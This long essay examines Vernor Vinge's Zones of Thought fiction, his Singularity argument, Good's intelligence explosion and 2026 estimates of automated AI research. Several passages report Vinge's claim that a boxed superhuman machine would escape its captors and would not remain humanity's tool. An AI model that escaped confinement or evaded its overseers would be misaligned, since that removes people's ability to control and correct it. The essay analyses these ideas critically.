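# The Zones of Thought: Vernor Vinge's answer to the problem of writing about superintelligence

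## What Vinge meant by the Singularity

The Zones of Thought are the regions of a fictional Milky Way where the American novelist Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) set three novels and a novella. Each Zone has its own limit on how intelligent a mind or machine can become. Superintelligence, meaning a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task, exists in this galaxy, but far from Earth. Vinge designed the galaxy this way because he expected people to create minds greater than their own within decades, an event he called the Singularity, and he thought no human author could describe the world after it.

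Vinge trained as a mathematician and received his doctorate from the University of California, San Diego, in 1971. He taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he retired to write full-time. His first story appeared in 1965. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he firmly established his reputation with *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers who meet in a virtual world. Three of his later novels won the Hugo Award, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on each year.

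In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge traced his first printed attempt at the Singularity to an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. His full statement came ten years later in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He argued that technology was about to produce entities with greater-than-human intelligence. The Singularity is the point at which this happens and earlier models of the future stop working. He saw four ways to reach it: someone might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become so closely joined to their machines that the combination counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect itself.

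Vinge expected the models to fail because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work. Humans can try out an action in their heads first, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a mind that ran such trials much faster still would be as different from us as we are from other animals. It would also take over technical progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds. The argument is suggestive rather than conclusive, and Vinge admitted that he had only analogies to offer about what the world would look like a month or two after the Singularity.

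Vinge's Singularity requires superhuman intelligence. Rapid advances in energy, medicine and robotics would not qualify on their own. The word "singularity" was already in use, because the mathematician Stan Ulam had recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge read von Neumann as talking about ordinary progress, only more of it. Without superhuman intelligence, Vinge thought, people would merely get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

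The Singularity, as defined, is a limit on forecasting. Someone could accept that limit and still think that a novelist can portray a greater mind, or that people could understand one after meeting it. Vinge did not always distinguish forecasting from portrayal and understanding, and he wrote that the most careful extrapolations of science-fiction writers now ended in "the unknowable".

### Good's argument and Vinge's additions

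The reasoning behind a runaway of this kind is older than Vinge. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist and a contemporary of Alan Turing, set it out in an article that CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, dates to 1964 and that appeared in book form in 1966. It has three steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
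2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design better ones again, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

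The weakest step in Good's argument is the one from a single better machine to an explosion. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the endless series finishes within two years. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last and takes twice as long, the machines keep getting better without an explosion. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no reason to expect the first case rather than the second.

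Vinge thought that Good had captured the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good still treated the machine as an invention that its makers would use. Vinge replied that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He did not think laws could stop it either, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that banning one only ensures that someone else gets it first.

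He also rejected the hope, which he attributed to the engineer Eric Drexler, that people could confine a superhuman machine and safely examine what it produced. If masters who thought a million times more slowly than you locked you in your house, he argued, you would surely find a way out over years of your own time. He called a human-like mind that runs much faster than ours "weak superhumanity." Strong superhumanity would be different in kind, and speeding up a human mind would not produce it. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would reach even one human insight in a thousand years of dog thoughts.

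The distinction matters for fiction because a patient reader could follow a weakly superhuman character, whose every thought is one a person might have had, but could not follow a strongly superhuman one in the same way. Vinge conceded that it is hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he believed that thinking about it would produce the best guesses about the world after the Singularity. He complained that many speculations about superintelligence assumed the weak kind without saying so.

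### The forecast, and how it stands in late 2026

In 1993 Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based his estimate mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that machines would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, so that the computers of the day might be too weak by a factor of as much as ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, engineers would fail to automate the design work needed to keep improving hardware, performance would begin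 to level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever wake up.

In December 2012, Vinge told SFmag, a Hungarian science-fiction site, that he still thought we were on track for the Singularity on the schedule he had discussed in 1993. He gave no reasons. He had also taken seriously the possibility that it would not happen, and in 2007 gave a talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

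Four years of Vinge's window remain, and both sides of the present dispute treat the event as still to come. Researchers have now begun to measure Good's loop. On 28 September 2026 more than twenty researchers published a paper on it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

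Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, open by citing Good and define the explosion as an acceleration that packs years of AI advances into months or less. They conclude that productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. Their evidence of how far automation has gone comes largely from AI companies. Anthropic, for instance, reported that in March 2026 AI systems did 1% of its research and development work on their own, with only broad human oversight, and that by August the share was 26%.

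They also quantify the step that Good took for granted. The quantity *r*, the "returns to research effort", describes how the pace of progress changes once machines do all the research, when better software enlarges the automated workforce but new ideas become harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the growing workforce and progress slows. At exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate. Above 1, it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. An earlier analysis of historical data by Ho and Whitfill gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

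An intelligence explosion might not happen, for several reasons. The estimates of *r* rest on limited data and simplified models. Experiments need computing power, and if the amount they need grows in proportion to the largest training runs, the little evidence available suggests that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more. Some research tasks may be hard to automate, which is close to the obstacle Vinge named in 1993.

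Ramez Naam, himself a science-fiction novelist, made the sceptical case a day before the paper appeared. According to the summary in Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, that diminishing returns will demand exponentially more computing power and money, and that progress shows no sign yet of speeding up. CSET reports that some observers find the current use of AI tools in human-run research unremarkable, much like the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

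The claim that nothing has sped up was challenged within two months. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal records and found an acceleration that began in late 2025. They guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Smith, writing on 20 November, warns that the data are not public and that readers must largely guess how much to believe. Several forecasters still moved their dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under one half.

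The year 2030 looks far less eccentric now than it must have looked in 1993, though the forecast could easily fail. Even an intelligence explosion by then would not necessarily be the Singularity as Vinge meant it. Chan and colleagues expect that expert-level systems would give a single company the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. Those systems would be roughly at our level, nearer to weak superhumanity than to strong, and the Singularity would depend on what they went on to build.

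### The novels

Vinge wrote hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science and work out the consequences of invented technology consistently. He described hard science-fiction writers as those who try to write specific stories about all that technology may do for us. Space opera is interstellar adventure fiction with many worlds, species and fleets. It needs characters of roughly human ability who still fly the ships and fight the wars thousands of years from now. A hard science-fiction writer who believes in the Singularity has to explain why superintelligence has not displaced those characters. Vinge told SFmag that he invented the Zones to get a cosmology in which his stories would not have to confront the Singularity directly.

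The Zones stories, in order of publication, are:

- "The Blabber" (1988), a novella that introduced the Tines, an alien species, and takes place after the events of the next book.
- *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which shared the Hugo Award in 1993 with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*.
- *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), a prequel and also a Hugo winner. According to SF Encyclopedia it takes place some 30,000 years earlier, though other accounts give 20,000.
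- *The Children of the Sky* (2011), a sequel that opens ten years after *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

In 2012 Vinge thought that the story needed two or three more novels. He published none of them.

*A Fire Upon the Deep* begins when human researchers open an ancient archive in the Transcend, the outermost Zone, and wake the Blight, a malevolent superintelligence that goes on to absorb whole civilisations. One ship escapes with sleeping children aboard and lands on the world of the Tines, doglike creatures with medieval technology who think only as packs. The Tines kill the adults and draw two of the children into opposite sides of a war. Old One, another superintelligence (Vinge calls such beings Powers), rebuilds a man named Pham Nuwen from the wreckage of a spaceship to serve as its agent, and pours what it knows into him when the Blight kills it. Pham sets out with Ravna Bergsndot, a human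 librarian, and two plant-like alien traders to rescue the children. Hostile fleets follow them because the refugee ship also carries a weapon against the Blight. Pham dies setting off the weapon, which pushes the Slow Zone, the region that contains Earth, outward by thousands of light years. This engulfs the Blight, kills trillions of bystanders and strands the surviving rescuers and children among the Tines.

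## The story John W. Campbell would not print

Vinge first planned a story about a superhuman mind in 1962, when he was a senior in high school. He recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link from his mind to a computer. He thought he might be the first person to write about this. Others already had, though the theme was rare at the time. He reasoned that memory is only the retrieval of information, which machines can do, so perhaps hardware could augment human reason as well. He called this intelligence amplification, to distinguish it from artificial intelligence, because the machine strengthens a mind that already exists.

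In the plot, scientists would experiment on chimpanzees before they tried the amplifier on the hero. Vinge told the whole plot to his younger sister, who was in tenth grade, and she said it sounded pretty dull except for the chimpanzee part. He saw that she had a point. He thought the chimpanzee's story had an obvious ending, and that once it had made him famous he could write "the important story, the one with a human hero". John W. Campbell, who had edited the magazine *Analog* (called *Astounding* until 1960) since 1937, liked the chimpanzee too, and he bought "Bookworm, Run!" and printed it in 1966.

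### "Bookworm, Run!"

The hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee who lives in a secret laboratory in a maze of tunnels under the Upper Peninsula of Michigan. Researchers have coupled his brain to an optical computer and programmed the computer to work the way his mind does, so that the two cooperate as closely as the parts of a human brain. Norman is bright, curious and lazy. He has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old and would rather read science fiction than study history. To program his computer, the researchers had to connect it to Files, the machine that holds all the US government's information, secret or not, and by accident the connection stays open.

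The general in charge finds this out from a traffic log. Files normally supplies about ten billion bits a day. Within ten days the figure passes a trillion, and then a hundred trillion, which most of the technicians blame on a mechanical error. Files has by then supplied almost as much information as it contains. Norman now has access to everything the United States knows, and he runs for the border with his favourite books and a portable typewriter wrapped in a bedsheet, but the authorities catch him. In *Singularity*, a review of Vinge's career, Olson takes the ending to mean that if this technology makes a chimpanzee a match for the best that the country can offer, applying it to a human would change humanity and human society beyond recognition.

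Vinge could write Norman because the computer raises the chimpanzee's reasoning to that of a clever child, and Vinge had recently been a clever child who read everything he could find. The link to Files also gives Norman a memory that no human has, which Vinge conveys by quoting documents. When Norman passes a transport vehicle, he recalls its maintenance manual, including the penalties for unauthorised use. He can't always stop these memories. When he needs a password, he instead recalls a report on the mathematics of pass codes, and screams as its cross-references and notes overwhelm him. He remembers the instructions for flying a light aircraft perfectly but still stalls it just after take-off.

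The Alexandrian's review of *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* compares Norman's condition to having Google plugged straight into your brain, and argues that we cannot really imagine the jump from knowing a few things to knowing everything because we have not made it. Norman is evidence against this, since he has the contents of Files in his head and remains an anxious, likeable child. A perfect memory gives a character facts, which an author can look up. The human hero would have been harder to write, because the computer would also have raised his reasoning from a level Vinge shared to one nobody had ever reached.

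### The refusal

Vinge eventually tried a human hero. According to the blog essay *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), Campbell rejected the attempt, telling him, "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Secondary accounts disagree about what Campbell refused. Some call it a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", while the 2012 essay describes it as Vinge's original story, which he had set aside for the chimpanzee's. Vinge's own note partly supports both. He thought of the human hero first, and the chimpanzee began as an episode in the man's story, but after his sister's verdict Vinge decided the human story should come second. Campbell therefore received a later attempt at the older idea, not an early draft of the story he had bought.

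Campbell's two sentences are about writing. The 2012 essay interprets them to mean that people lack the intellectual tools to understand someone with superhuman intelligence, and infers that we could not comprehend a society of such people either. Campbell may well have believed this, but it goes considerably further than what he wrote, and his record as an editor suggests a narrower reading. In 1948 he published "In Hiding", Wilmar Shiras's story of a superhumanly intelligent boy who decides to trust a doctor with his secret. Worlds Without End's *Reading the Pulps 10* quotes Campbell's comment that he liked the story and "bought it at once". He later took two more stories from her. In Reason's interview *Superhuman Imagination*, Vinge listed Campbell's own fiction among the stories that had pointed him towards the Singularity.

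So Campbell cannot have ruled out superhuman characters altogether. He may have objected to a hero whose mind outgrows the author's during the story. Shiras avoided that difficulty because the children in her stories are superhuman from the start and most have learned to hide it.

### From a rejected story to a wall across the future

Vinge told *Reason* that the idea of the Singularity had informed most of his writing since "Bookworm, Run!". He first used the word in 1982, on a panel at the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. His column in *Omni* followed in January 1983, under the heading "First Word". Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* reproduces a scan of the page and presents it as the first printed use of the term in its present sense.

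He explained the connection with the chimpanzee in a 1987 collection, *True Names... and Other Dangers*. He wrote that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Leggiere (1998) included the passage among the extracts published with a short review of the book, *True Names...And Other Dangers*. A mailing-list message headed *Re: What is the singularity?* quotes more of it. When people create intelligences greater than their own, Vinge continued, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down and "the world will pass beyond our understanding". At best, writers could creep up on the Singularity and "hang ten on its edge", a surfing term for riding with all ten toes over the front of the board.

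Quotations of this passage differ over who has the problem. In the mailing-list message, it is a problem "we face" whenever we consider creating greater minds, but in *a tribute to vernor vinge* (2024), it is one "writers face". The first wording extends the problem beyond writers to everyone, and Vinge's argument moved in that direction.

*Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) quotes the foreword to the same book, where Vinge recalls that as a boy he wanted interstellar empires, supercomputers, artificial intelligence and effective immortality. All of it seemed possible, "yet there were inescapable consequences of unbridled optimism". If you get the artificial intelligence, you probably don't get the empires, or at least not with people like us running them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and also writes fiction, admired Vinge for this because he thought a good philosophy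 contradicts its owner's wishes, which shows it has a logic of its own.

By 1993 Vinge was describing the difficulty as one shared by hard science fiction writers in general, who increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, he wrote. Galactic empires might once have seemed to belong to the posthuman age, but now, "sadly", even interplanetary ones did.

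The same essay returned to the technology of "Bookworm, Run!". Vinge thought intelligence amplification was very likely a much easier route to superhumanity than artificial intelligence, because evolution has solved the hardest problems of building a mind. He proposed a more modest version of the experiment on Norman, in which the developing brains of animal embryos would have access to complex simulated neural structures. In the long run, he thought, some of the animals might show "interesting intellectual abilities". He had hoped that this approach would also be clearly safer, but concluded that it might not be, since amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" with all the competitive instincts humans evolved.

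The wall is a harder problem than ordinary obsolescence, which Vinge described to a journalist in 1999. In the early 1960s, he said in Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*, it was easy to have ideas that would not come true for twenty or thirty years, but now it was very hard to keep up. A friend had told him that "True Names", his novella about hackers, was too far out when it appeared, and when she reread it four years later she found it too conventional. A writer can fight obsolescence by guessing better, but that does not help with the wall, because minds unlike the writer's would be doing the inventing. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that we can no more imagine events beyond the Singularity than a flatworm can imagine opera, and that this makes long-term thinking impractical almost by definition.

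### The argument in steps

The reasoning that leads from the rejected story to the 1993 essay runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology can raise the intelligence of an existing mind or create a new one.
2. A method that raises a chimpanzee to the human level could raise a human to a level that nobody has ever occupied.
3. An author can give a character only thoughts that the author is able to have.
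4. So no author can portray the thinking of such a mind.
5. Greater minds would soon direct technical progress, and what happened next would depend on what they thought of.
6. So no forecaster can extrapolate past the point where they appear.
7. Readers are no cleverer than authors and forecasters, so they could not understand that world even if someone handed them a true account of it.

Steps 4, 6 and 7 are the claims about portrayal, forecasting and understanding that Vinge tended to run together. The passage about the abyss moves from a failure of extrapolation to a failure of understanding, but the first doesn't imply the second. Understanding an idea is far easier than having it, and every year students work through proofs that none of them would have found. Readers might therefore understand a great deal that no author could have written. Portrayal also differs from forecasting, because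 a novelist needs only one thing that a greater mind might plausibly do, while a forecaster needs the thing that it will do. A novelist in 1900 could have invented a convincing physicist without any idea of what physicists were about to discover.

Vinge's division of superhumanity into weak and strong helps here, because the three claims do not hold up equally well under each kind. A weakly superhuman mind running a million times faster than ours, the speed Vinge gave his prisoner in a locked house, lives through about 2,700 years in one of our days. In a minute and a half, it thinks for as long as a novelist who spends three years on a book. The novelist can still portray it, because a story reports only a few of any character's thoughts, and a reader could follow these.

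To predict what the fast mind will have invented a month from now, a forecaster would have to anticipate some eighty thousand years of human-like research. Recorded history covers about five thousand years, and nobody at its beginning could have predicted the present. Weak superhumanity is therefore enough to defeat detailed forecasts, even though authors could still portray such a mind and readers could still understand it.

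Vinge thought, however, that a mind of this sort would probably "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. He gave no reason at that point, but later in the essay he argued that an immortal mind would have to keep growing, since one of fixed capacity would end up repeating itself, like a loop of tape, within a few thousand years. A mind running a million times faster than ours would live through those years in a day or two of outside time. To keep doing anything interesting, it would have to grow, and growth would take it towards the strong kind.

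Vinge used the example of the speeded-up dog to explain strong superhumanity. If that dog were an author and spent its thousand years trying to portray its owner filling in a tax return, it could describe an owner who sits at a table for a long time and ignores the ball. It could also predict a few things, such as dinner, or a walk once the lead comes off its hook. But it could not portray what the owner is thinking, and no amount of extra time would help it understand. If strongly superhuman minds are to us as we are to dogs, the claims about portrayal and understanding are both largely right.

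The weak point is the "if". A dog has no writing or arithmetic, and no language in which anyone could explain taxation to it. Humans have all of these, and computers to do the parts that are too long for them. They might be able to follow, slowly and in translation, a good deal that they could never have thought of, and Vinge's critics made this point to him in 1998. Vinge offered the example only as an intuition. It does show that some differences between minds are not differences of speed, but it can't settle whether another such difference lies between us and some greater mind.

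The hero Vinge planned in 1962 would have had to cross this gap. In the 1993 essay, Vinge imagined a mind that has grown for a very long time and looks back at what it once was. It would be everything the original had been, "but vastly more", and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have with its former self. He had already tried to depict such a change in "True Names", where a hacker called Mr. Slippery gains control of computers all over the world. In a line that Leggiere quotes, the man he used to be is by then "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". The image works very well, but Vinge uses it to convey the size of the new mind and doesn't describe what that mind thinks.

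### Characters cleverer than their authors

Step 3 of the argument is false as it stands, because authors often write characters cleverer than themselves. Sherlock Holmes is the usual example. In Arthur Conan Doyle's *A Study in Scarlet* (1887), Holmes shakes hands with Dr Watson and remarks that Watson has been in Afghanistan. He later explains that he took less than a second to infer this from Watson's medical and military manner, tanned face and pale wrists, haggard look, and stiffly held left arm.

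Doyle had two advantages over Holmes. He could take days over an inference that Holmes makes in a second, and he knew the answer beforehand. He had decided that Watson had been in Afghanistan, and could work backwards from that to the signs Holmes would notice. Doyle could make sure Holmes was right, but in real life the inference would be shaky, since an army surgeon back from the Zulu war of 1879 might have looked much the same.

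Other authors can use the same methods. In his guide to intelligent characters, Yudkowsky advises authors to ask what they would do in the character's place instead of relying on signs of genius such as chess and long words. An author who does this, and who has a month to answer a question that the character must answer on the spot, will create a character who thinks noticeably faster than the author. Step 3 should therefore say that an author can give a character only thoughts that the author could reach with plenty of time and control over the evidence.

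There is still a limit, though a higher one. Extra time only makes up for a difference in speed, so it can help an author write about weak superhumanity but nothing beyond that, just as a thousand years did not help the dog.

An author can give a character answers that other people found. A novelist could let a character in 1600 work out calculus and the theory of relativity in an afternoon, and copy both from a textbook. The character would then surpass every individual who ever lived, including the author. But people did discover these things, working together over centuries, so the character still thinks human thoughts, only impossibly fast. To portray strong superhumanity this way, the novelist would have to copy an answer that no human effort could reach, and no textbook contains one.

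Shiras's stories, which she collected and extended in 1953 as *Children of the Atom*, suggest where the method reaches its limits. According to EBSCO's *Children of the Atom by Wilmar H. Shiras*, the children work out how to help a child among them who has little or no capacity for empathy, which the adult in charge of them cannot do. They also conceive a grand theory that will link all branches of knowledge and the arts. Shiras doesn't have to work out this theory, because the plot interrupts the children before they can begin. But when a televangelist denounces them as the devil's spawn and a mob gathers, she has to give them a plan that works on the page. Zweig, in *Dani Zweig's Belated Reviews*, thought that Shiras "wimps out a bit" here, because she decides that the way to deal with ordinary people is to be ordinary. A superhuman child might choose exactly that, but a reader can't tell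 such a choice from an author running out of ideas.

An author can also leave out the thoughts and show only their results. Vinge, who later wrote of science fiction's "bag of tricks" for keeping superhuman machines away from the plot, had done this by 1972 in "Original Sin", which takes place after the Singularity. Olson describes how little the story explains. The humans carry a 'mam'ri, something like a pile of cloth with sparkling lights in it, which they fold and finger until things happen. Somebody mentions travelling between the stars and adds "remember spaceships?" The human police, who are enforcing an embargo on advanced technology, can give smugglers runs of very bad luck without knowing exactly where the smugglers are. Readers can see why anyone would fear such police. Vinge did not need to know how the police do it, and because he was not making a forecast, nobody can prove him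 wrong.

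## The four Zones and their rules

In "Original Sin" Vinge could leave the workings of the superhuman world unexplained. The Zones novels are much longer, and their fleets and trading companies need rules. Those rules all rest on one invented law, that minds and machines work better the farther they are from the centre of the galaxy.

### The first Zones story

Vinge wrote "The Blabber" over the Christmas break of 1987–88. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* (1993), he recalled that he had already worked out most of the background of the Zones and the Tines but did not yet know the details of the novel. The story came out in 1988 in *New Destinies*, a magazine in paperback form, and in his collection *Threats... and Other Promises*. According to Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures*, readers now remember the collection mainly for this novella.

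The story takes place on a planet just inside the Slow Zone, where emigrants from the Great Lakes region of North America have founded a colony. Traders from the Beyond offer advanced technology in exchange for human cultural artefacts. Brown (2017), in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, found a joy in the story that he had not seen in Vinge's earlier work, and thought Vinge had escaped the limits of strict extrapolation while staying consistent. Brown describes only three regions, with superhuman beings living in the Beyond. *A Fire Upon the Deep* adds a fourth region, the Transcend, for these beings and leaves the Beyond to minds roughly as capable as ours.

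"The Blabber" takes place several thousand years after the novels, according to Kincaid's interview *In Deep*. Vinge found that writing the later story first helped him more often than it got in the way, because it gave the novel what he called boundary conditions. He also tried to expand the novella into a novel. He told Blaschke in the interview *Vernor Vinge* (2003) that he had about 90,000 words of it, but he later told Kincaid that he had written 20,000 to 40,000 and given up too easily.

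### From the centre outward

Vinge wrote novels the way he wrote programs, with hidden comments among the lines. In 1993 the online publisher Brad Templeton released *A Fire Upon the Deep* on a CD-ROM with more than 70,000 words of these comments, according to *Hugo - Nebula Anthology 1993*. Vinge warned that the comments were often cryptic and inconsistent, and that later books might contradict them. Still, they show him setting the rules and checking them against each other. The annotated *Chapter 7*, in which the librarian Ravna first talks to Pham Nuwen, gives the speeds for the Slow Zone and the Bottom of the Beyond.

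| Zone | Brains | Machines | Ships and messages | Who lives there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Almost nothing that counts as thought | Even ordinary computers fail | Slower than light, with nobody aboard fit to steer | No civilisations |
| Slow Zone | Human-level thought | Ordinary computing, but nothing conscious and nothing equal to a person | Slower than light; the best human ships reach about 0.3 of its speed | Old Earth, the Qeng Ho trading fleets, many other isolated civilisations |
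| Beyond: Bottom | Human-level thought | Limited automation | Faster than light, at about one light-year a day | The Tines, among others |
| Beyond: Middle | Human-level thought | Good automation, the best of it imported from higher up | Faster than at the Bottom | Relay, a hub of the galaxy's communications network |
| Beyond: High | Human-level thought | The best machines outside the Transcend | The fastest ships outside the Transcend | Straumli Realm, the human civilisation that woke the Blight |
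| Transcend | Humans remain human, but greater minds can exist | Superintelligence | Extremely fast computer networks between the stars | The Powers |

The Zones are probably flattened, although *Two Vernor Vinge Book Reviews* describes them as concentric spheres around the centre of the galaxy. According to *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, their boundaries roughly follow the average density of the galaxy, which is highest at the centre and falls towards the rim and above and below the disc. This fits Relay's location in the Middle Beyond, twenty thousand light-years off the galactic plane, where it has a clear line of sight to 30% of the Beyond. A ship can therefore leave the Slow Zone by travelling either out of the disc or towards its rim.

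A Slow Zone ship travelling at 0.3 of the speed of light would take about 67,000 years to cover 20,000 light-years. At the speed possible at the Bottom of the Beyond, the trip takes about 55 years. The *Expert Review* also quotes a figure of 50 light-years an hour for the higher Zones, which would cut the trip to less than seventeen days. An empire spanning thousands of light-years is therefore impractical in the Slow Zone but quite manageable in the higher Zones.

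### Why machines lose more than brains

Characters in the novels describe the Zones in terms of height. The Transcend is at the top, the Depths are at the bottom, and a ship heading inward goes down. Conditions in the Beyond improve steadily with height, so the Bottom, Middle and High Beyond are parts of a single Zone.

Relay shows what this does to machinery. Its docks stretch for a thousand kilometres and float above a planet on antigravity fabric. The fabric wears out and needs constant replacement, which takes more trade with the High Beyond than most star clusters could afford. At Ravna's home, a square metre might cost an academic's annual income and wear out within a year. Relay also imports its best processors from the High Beyond. Software degrades too. The Slashdot review of the annotated edition gives the example of a ship's translation programs, which get worse as the ship nears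 the Slow Zone.

Living brains lose much less than computers do on the way down. A person from the High Beyond can go to the Bottom, or even into the Slow Zone, and still think. Clute (2020) writes in his *Introduction* to a new edition of the novel that atomic interactions are faster in the Slow Zone than in the Depths. If that were the whole explanation, brains and computers should slow down together, since both are made of atoms. In a note to the seventh chapter, Vinge asked himself whether he had made it plausible that the Zones affect both intelligence and faster-than-light travel, and one of his consultants answered, "Not really, so far."

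Whatever the physics, Vinge had to stop machines at a lower level of intelligence than brains to keep the Singularity out of the Slow Zone. If the law had set one maximum level of intelligence for each Zone, the Slow Zone's would have had to be at least human, because people can think there. Engineers on Earth could then build a machine as clever as a person and run it a thousand times faster, and Earth would have weak superhumanity.

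Vinge limits superintelligence less firmly in the Beyond. The novelist Jo Walton's *A Finite Future* (2011) lists human-equivalent artificial intelligence among the things that work there, and her earlier review, *The Net of a Million Lies* (Reactor, 2009), says that nothing requiring more than human-level intelligence is possible there. Yet a million human-equivalent machines working together for a century could do things that no person could. The rule has to limit speed and numbers as well as cleverness, or some societies in the Beyond will outgrow it. Vinge half admits this in the novel, where moving to the Transcend is one of the ordinary ways for a civilisation in the Beyond to end. Chapter 7 mentions it alongside losing interest and dying in an apocalypse.

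### One machine, all the way down

Suppose a Power in the Transcend builds an intelligent machine and installs it on a hospital ship that is carrying one human doctor toward the centre of the galaxy.

1. In the Transcend, the machine invents treatments that the doctor can't follow even when it explains them. She is effectively a passenger.
2. In the High Beyond, it can no longer invent such treatments. It still talks, diagnoses patients and argues with the doctor as a colleague. It can also repeat any old prescription that is only chemistry, but devices that depend on the conditions of the Transcend have stopped working.
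3. In the Middle Beyond, it is duller, and its parts fail faster than the crew can replace them without supplies from higher up.
4. At the Bottom, its translations for alien patients are so rough that the doctor has to check them. The ship makes about a light-year a day.
5. In the Slow Zone, nobody is left in the machine to talk to. It keeps records, calculates doses and sounds alarms, as a hospital computer on Earth would. The faster-than-light drive is dead, and the doctor is now the cleverest mind on board.
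6. At the edge of the Depths, the alarms fail as well, and the doctor no longer remembers what they were for.

Pham Nuwen has lived through something very like the last stage. He tells Ravna that he joined a fleet whose captain reasoned that the oldest civilisations must live near the galactic core. The ships headed inward for a thousand years, and after 250 light-years they began to lose touch with one another. Some showed signs of computer failure, others of gross incompetence. The survivors suspected a faulty component. Pham remembers fooling with the life-support system at "about IQ 60", and thinks that is probably what killed them.

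Pham was not in Vinge's earliest draft, in which Ravna was a secret agent with an alien helper. Vinge had written as far as the fall of Relay when he discarded that version as too weak. He replaced the helper with Pham partly because Pham could be a direct witness to the Slow Zone and the Depths.

The second stage of the descent points to a gap in the rules. The Zones limit how well a mind can think in a given place, but they don't stop the results of its thinking from travelling. A Power could write down the formula for a drug, a proof, or a better design for an ordinary engine, and a courier could take it to the Slow Zone, where it would still work. The rules alone therefore don't explain why superhuman knowledge doesn't flood the lower Zones. Part of Vinge's explanation is that most Powers take little interest in what lies below them, and part is that communication is difficult. In one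 note he wondered whether eavesdropping on the Beyond might become exponentially harder from the Transcend, which would explain why a Power needs a local agent. But he saw that if listening were that difficult, Relay could hardly be in touch with the Beyond of another galaxy.

### Boundaries that move

The border between the Slow Zone and the Beyond drifts, and sometimes it surges. A surge can cover a ship that was flying safely through the Bottom of the Beyond and stop its faster-than-light drive. This happens to the rescue ship in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which escapes. Ships that work near the border often carry a second, slower-than-light engine and suspended animation equipment in case this happens. If the border moves ten light-years past a ship and stays there, a crossing that would have taken ten days takes more than thirty years at 0.3 of the speed of light.

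The weapon Pham sets off at the end of the novel does the same thing on a far larger scale. A ship caught three thousand light-years inside the new border would need ten thousand years to get out. *The Children of the Sky* takes place on the Tines' planet in the years that follow, while a hostile fleet is still on its way. Vinge told Ottinger (2011), in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, that nobody there knows when it might arrive.

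Nobody in *A Fire Upon the Deep* knows whether the Zones are natural or made by a mind. Their boundaries follow the density of matter, which suggests a natural origin, but whoever built the weapon knew how to move a boundary, so a mind might also have drawn them. Walton treats the matter as settled in *A Finite Future*, where she writes that superhuman intelligences have physically divided up the galaxy. In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* (2011) she guesses that the strange objects in *A Deepness in the Sky*, including a star that switches on and off, belong to a probe that someone sent towards the Depths, and that some of them are decayed technology.

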